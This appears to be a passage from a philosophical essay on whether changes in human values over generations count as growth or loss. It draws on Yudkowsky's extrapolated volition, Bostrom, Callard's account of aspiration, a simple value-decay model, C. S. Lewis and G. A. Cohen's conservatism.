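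Higher-order values, which are values about one's own values, help explain why people can welcome the first kind of change. An example is wanting one's values to improve through experience and argument. One reader pointed out that anyone who lives to see the future will update their values in response to it, and said that wanting this to happen was part of the reader's own present values. The reader wanted future decisions to be made by beings who had seen what the future was actually like and thought about it, and saw no reason why dying early should change that. By such a person's present values, a future that followed better-informed opinions would be better than one that followed all their present opinions.

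This removes much of the original tension, but only for change that comes through learning. A person can want her descendants to know better than she does and still object if they lose interest in other people's company because solitary people had more children.

It can also be hard to tell which values are the general ones. In the conversation with Hanson that Lantz paraphrases, Katja Grace suggests that people's values about means change a great deal while their deeper values stay much the same. She wouldn't mind coming to like different foods, for example, but she would mind no longer enjoying what she ate. Hanson answers that people don't know which of their aims are deep. They can't say whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits. He describes a ladder of abstraction, on which someone who loves a song might accept its disappearance as long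 as people still like hip hop, then the end of hip hop as long as people like music, and then the end of music as long as people enjoy something complex and difficult that lets them show skill. He says he can find no principle for deciding where to stop.

Grace replies that people have reason to preserve whatever they value, even if they can't describe it well. That seems right, and it suggests being wary of very general descriptions of what people value. A description general enough to cover every possible successor to music will also cover things that nobody would miss. For example, "difficult activities that take skill" includes filling in a complicated tax return.

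### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, offers a more systematic way to tell growth from loss. He was proposing a goal for an extremely powerful AI, but the idea doesn't depend on that use. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew and understood more. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew. In harder cases, Fred would have to study new subjects, think for much longer or outgrow a hatred that he wishes he didn't feel. For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky would have the AI act only on wishes that tend to agree once everyone's have been extrapolated. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, gives the example that nearly all humans might want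 not to end up as paperclips.

Yudkowsky measures the distance of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the original person. At a short distance, they would agree as soon as they heard the explanation; at a medium distance, the answer would seem obvious, but only after a long education; and at a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. He thinks very distant selves should have much more power to forbid things than to demand them. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, he thinks that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

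Yudkowsky also separates the "human", which is what people are, from the "humane", which is what they wish they were. This distinction is a useful correction to the idea of preserving evolved desires, since hatred and the urge to dominate evolved too. He hopes extrapolation would bring out the better side of human nature, but says he isn't sure it would.

The main difficulty is that there may be no single answer to what somebody would want. Yudkowsky accepts this and distinguishes "spread", when the extrapolation could come out in several ways, from "muddle", when a person's wishes contradict each other. Bostrom describes a survey that asked Americans how long they would like to live, given their own expectations of old age. Only 27% said 100 or more. Later in the same survey, 64% said that living to 100 or beyond would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or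 stress. Better information might clear up this muddle, if people answering the first question were picturing years of bad health. It is less obvious what information would settle a conflict between ambition and family life, and two people who started out alike might settle it differently.

Bostrom (2005) uses a similar idea in *Transhumanist Values* to argue that we may already have values we have never thought of. He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it, provided you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Chimpanzees can't grasp human ambitions or philosophies, and we may be equally unable to grasp what would matter to beings with much greater abilities. If we would want those things once we understood them, they are values for us now, and exploring them would serve our present values.

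In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom imagines how you might become posthuman, which he defines as having a capacity for health, thought or emotion far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. At first your knee stops hurting, your mind becomes clearer, and you give up four hours of daily television to play the saxophone and write a novel. By your 170th birthday, you are playing games that combine dance and humour with faculties humans lack, and your music is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak. Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that it could be good for most people to have one. He calls his view a "conservative extension" of traditional values because people already want health, understanding and joy.

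The story is persuasive mainly because you still feel warmth for the people you love, help those in trouble and laugh with friends. Bostrom chose to include these things, but selection and labour markets need not preserve them. Even his version involves losing old friends. You used to spend weekends with them in the pub talking about football, and you replace them with new friends who discuss things of greater significance. You consider this an improvement, though your old friends might disagree.

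### Aspiring to values one does not yet have

Extrapolation starts from what a person already cares about, so it is unclear how it could lead to anything new. Suppose a student takes a course on classical music. It mostly bores her, but she suspects she is missing something. If she comes to love music because of values she already had, she has only worked out what those values implied. If her new love has no rational connection to her old values, it seems to have just happened to her, like catching a cold. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard 2018) adapts this dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson.

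Approving of a new value isn't enough to acquire it. A woman might conclude that, as a feminist, she ought to care about political activism, and still not care about it. Trying to change oneself doesn't resolve the dilemma either, if the person already appreciates the goal. Someone who joins a gym to become a person who likes exercise is acting on her existing concern for her health.

Callard's solution is to judge the student's early efforts by the standards of the music lover she is trying to become, whom the student "looks up to." This doesn't require the future to cause the past, because curiosity and a good teacher can explain how she changes. She can appreciate part of her reason for taking the course now, but only the person she becomes will fully see the rest. Callard calls this process aspiration.

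In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, Hanson and Callard discuss how people should revise their values. Hanson says most of what is in our heads got there quickly and carelessly, from films or parents, so we should be willing to reconsider nearly all of it. He thinks we can judge some values while holding others fixed, much as we do with beliefs. Callard agrees that people can do this, but thinks it leaves out a more radical way to improve. For her, a value combines beliefs with desires and emotions. She believes square dancing is valuable, for example, but has no desire to do it. She thinks doubt tests only whether a belief is true, and that people improve their values as a whole by trying to value something more fully than they do now. Other things they value may then become less prominent.

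Callard's theory describes a person who works to change herself. Parents and teachers can help, but they usually can't change her without her participation. This makes the theory difficult to apply to a species. A society might aspire in a looser sense, as when people commit to equality and spend generations finding out what it requires. But if selection weakened the love of company over several centuries, that wouldn't be aspiration even in the looser sense, because the change wouldn't come from anyone trying to learn.

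### Who judges whether a change was growth

Hardly any change will count as growth if people judge their descendants by the opinions they hold now, but almost every change will if the descendants judge, because most people approve of their own values. Callard's account looks vulnerable to this problem, since a recruit to a cult may also look up to the devoted member he hopes to become. She can reply that aspiration is a form of learning, and that the recruit has learned nothing if the cult's ideals are worthless, but somebody still has to decide whether they are.

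In another conversation paraphrased by Lantz, Hanson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed about whether past changes would pass this test. Mowshowitz thinks most people from the ancient world would, on reflection, endorse most modern values, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson lists changes they might hate. We no longer worship their gods or respect their family lines, we talk back to authority, and we care more about romance than about devotion to family. He adds that argument has seldom changed people's values, because people mostly go along with the world around them.

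If Hanson is right about that, much of the change we are glad of did not happen for the reasons we now give. Such change can still be growth. A society may stumble into a good practice and discover the reasons for it later, just as a child made to learn the piano may come to love it. But those reasons should be able to persuade someone who did not grow up with the practice.

Even if each generation approves of the next one's values, small steps can add up to a change that would appal the first generation. A better test compares the first generation with the last. The earlier people should be able to see the point of the later values, given the later people's knowledge and plenty of time to think. The later people should understand what their ancestors cared about and be able to justify giving it up. The abolition of slavery passes this test easily, because we know what slave owners wanted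 and why it was wrong to take it. People who had lost the desire for company because solitary workers earned more could explain how they lost it, but that explanation would not justify giving it up.

This test won't settle every dispute, because we can't actually spend ten years explaining modern life to an ancient Greek. It is mainly useful for ruling out changes that people can defend only by pointing out that they spread.

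### How much would survive many small changes

A simple model shows why small losses matter. Suppose that each generation keeps 99% of the values it inherits, and that lost values never return. The share of the original values that remains after *t* generations is:

0.99^t

If each generation loses 1% of the values it inherits, half of the original values are gone after 69 generations, or about two thousand years. After 500 generations, or 12,500 to 15,000 years, only 0.66% remain.

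The result is very different if some values don't change. If 60% of them form a stable core and the rest wear away as before, the share that remains is:

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.99^t

This levels off at 60%. Lost values might also return, as Hanson thinks forager inclinations did when people became rich. If each generation loses 1% of the original values it still has and recovers 4% of those already lost, the share that survives settles at 80%, where losses and recoveries balance.

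| Generations | Losses accumulate | 60% stable core | 4% of lost values return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 75% | 80% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 60% | 80% |

The record so far doesn't fit a pattern in which losses of basic evolved desires accumulate. Aboriginal Australians and Europeans have been separated for about 1,800 generations. If each people had permanently lost 1% of its remaining ancestral desires per generation, each would now have less than a ten-millionth of the original desires. Yet both still want company and respect. Norms about gods, marriage and honour have changed far more.

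One of Nesov's readers used a similar distinction to argue that the two sides in 2010 meant different things by "values". Goertzel and Hanson, who were calm about change, seemed to mean the values of a particular time and place. Yudkowsky seemed to mean values common to all civilisations so far, such as the view that you shouldn't stab someone who has just saved your life.

The model is very crude. Nobody can count values, and losing consciousness would matter far more than losing a taste for sonnets. The model also leaves out new values that people acquire. A core that looks stable may also be shrinking slowly. If it lost 0.01% per generation, 95% of it would remain after 500 generations, but only 37% after 10,000. The human core has probably lasted because everyone inherits much the same mental makeup, and people who could redesign minds would no longer have that protection.

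### Boredom and the desire for novelty

The desire for new things is itself evolved. Preserving human desires would therefore not mean preserving human life as it is now, because descendants as curious as we are would keep looking for new foods, stories and ways to live, probably including some we would not expect.

Yudkowsky fears that a mind without boredom might replay its best experience forever. The philosopher Bernard Williams worried about the opposite case, a life long enough for boredom to ruin it. His essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has taken an elixir and been 42 for 300 years. Everything has become joyless to her, so she refuses to take any more and dies. Williams thought this would happen to anyone. If a person's character stays the same, they will eventually have had every experience that could mean something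 to them. If their character changes enough to keep them interested, it is no longer clear why they should look forward to the later life, because it won't fulfil the aims they have now.

The dilemma is a version of the problem about descendants within a single life. Neither half seems quite as bad as Williams thought. Many pleasures survive repetition. Hunger comes back every day, and people rarely tire of their closest friends. A character can also change by steps that make sense at the time, as the music student's does. Bostrom imagines that Beethoven and Goethe were still alive and healthy. He says they might have become "rigid old grumps" who talked only about their youth, but they might also have kept growing as people and artists. Nobody has lived long enough for us to know which is more likely.

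In his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers life after technology has solved nearly all practical problems. People could easily prevent boredom by altering their brains, but making their lives really interesting would be harder. A man who spent a thousand years counting blades of grass with rapt attention would never feel bored, but most of us would not call his life interesting. People might also run short of great discoveries to make, since something like evolution can be discovered for the first time only once.

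People in a perfect world may miss more than novelty. Minds Almost Meeting's *Utopia* starts from the psychologist William James's account of a model community near Chautauqua, New York, where he went for a day and stayed for a week. James admired the place but wrote that he was relieved to return to a world with some danger and struggle.

Boredom is partly an unpleasant feeling and partly a desire for something else, so whether beings without it would lack anything depends on which part they had lost. A violinist who could practise scales all day without tedium would be lucky, as long as she still wanted to learn new pieces. If she lost that desire too, she wouldn't feel that anything was missing, but by our standards she would miss out on discovery and variety. She would also have lost one of the main motives for finding better values. A whole population like this might keep whatever values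 it had when its curiosity faded, without anyone having decided to make them permanent.

Such beings might answer that restlessness is just a quirk of creatures descended from foragers. According to a comment on *What is human morals and metamorals?*, human morality is better than an alien one only "in the sense that it is ours". If so, we couldn't prove to them that they were missing something. But we would still have our own reasons not to become like them, and people who want new experiences have to make that choice.

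### Arguments against fixing values

Someone who took the drift model seriously might want to fix human values in place before what we value is lost. The best-known warning against this comes from the writer C. S. Lewis, whose 1943 book *The Abolition of Man* Carlsmith discusses at length. Lewis imagines an age, perhaps the hundredth century, when people learn to make their descendants whatever they please through eugenics and scientific education. Later generations might have marvellous machines, but Lewis concludes that they would be weaker than their ancestors, because the planners would already have decided how the machines would be used. Even within the planners' own age, a few hundred people might make the decision for billions.

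Lewis supported teaching values to children. He compared good teachers to old birds who teach young ones to fly, and the planners to poultry-keepers who shape birds for purposes the birds don't know. A Roman father who believes that dying for one's country is noble can honestly teach this to his son. If he doesn't believe it, and merely finds it useful for sons to think so, he is treating the boy as a poultry-keeper treats his birds. Lewis thought the difference depended on an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, that binds both teacher and pupil. He also thought that only people who understood the spirit of traditional morality could properly reform it, which resembles the idea of extending values instead of replacing them.

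Carlsmith thinks Lewis was wrong about a good deal but takes his worry about tyranny seriously. He notes that it applies even to fair procedures. If everyone alive democratically decided the values of the future, they would still be a tiny number compared with the people affected. Yudkowsky tried to avoid this tyranny by giving the designers of his system no more say than anyone else. He also wanted the system to change course if people would predictably come to hate the result. But it would still start from the wishes of whoever was alive when someone switched it on.

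The argument remains fairly persuasive without the Tao, since it seems unfair to bind people who can't object. But if we declined to influence later generations, they would still get their values from advertisers, from fashion and from whichever inclinations led to the most descendants. So it matters more that they can examine and reject the values they inherit than that nobody tried to influence them.

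*Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI* describes a scenario in which aliens give humanity a machine that alters eggs and sperm so that children will care only about building pyramids to honour the sun god Ra. The post argues that parents would do nothing wrong by refusing to use it. It argues that they should also refuse a machine that would give children exactly the same values as their parents, because it would take away some of the children's freedom and their ability to change their minds. Someone can accept that values will change and still think it would be terrible if people came to approve of torture. Hanson has likewise remarked that we are often revolted by the idea of children so committed to certain teachings that they can no longer question them.

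In the second case, if the parents value open-mindedness, children with exactly their values will be open-minded too, and will probably end up disagreeing with them. Copying the parents' values would then do very little to make those values permanent. To keep the children in agreement for life, the machine would have to remove their open-mindedness, and so would fail to copy something the parents value. Anyone who wants their values to improve faces the same problem in trying to freeze them.

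### Keeping good things that already exist

Careful thought can also destroy values. People often try to make their values more coherent by finding a simple principle behind many separate concerns. *Value systematization* describes this as a trade-off between simplicity and preserving existing values, and gives utilitarianism as the clearest example. Someone who cared too much about simplicity might reason themselves into giving up most of what they used to love.

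In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep something valuable that already exists, even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. Cohen was a socialist, and his conservatism concerned valuable things, not politics. For example, a museum shouldn't burn a good painting to make room for a slightly better one. On his view, people who would always make the exchange care about the amount of value in the world but not enough about the particular things that have it. A large enough gain can still justify replacing something, and his argument doesn't apply to injustice, because injustice isn't valuable.

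Cohen's argument, applied to the long-run future, would give people a reason to keep human friendship even if engineers could design creatures whose friendships were slightly better. This claim is more modest than Yudkowsky's fear that nearly all value would vanish without human values, and easier to accept.

Cohen's argument fits particular things better than general desires. A painting is irreplaceable in a way that the capacity for friendship may not be, since each generation makes new friends. The argument gives us a reason to conserve what we have, but it doesn't imply that every later age should want the same things. If our successors had strange but valuable ways of life, then by the same argument they would have a reason to keep those, even if they could go back to ours.

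Cohen's view also leaves plenty of room for novelty, because people can usually make new things without destroying old ones. Goertzel hopes that some people could become superbeings while others stayed human, which would satisfy both the wish for growth and the wish to keep what we value. These wishes conflict when there isn't room for both, which might happen if minds that copied themselves freely competed for the same resources.
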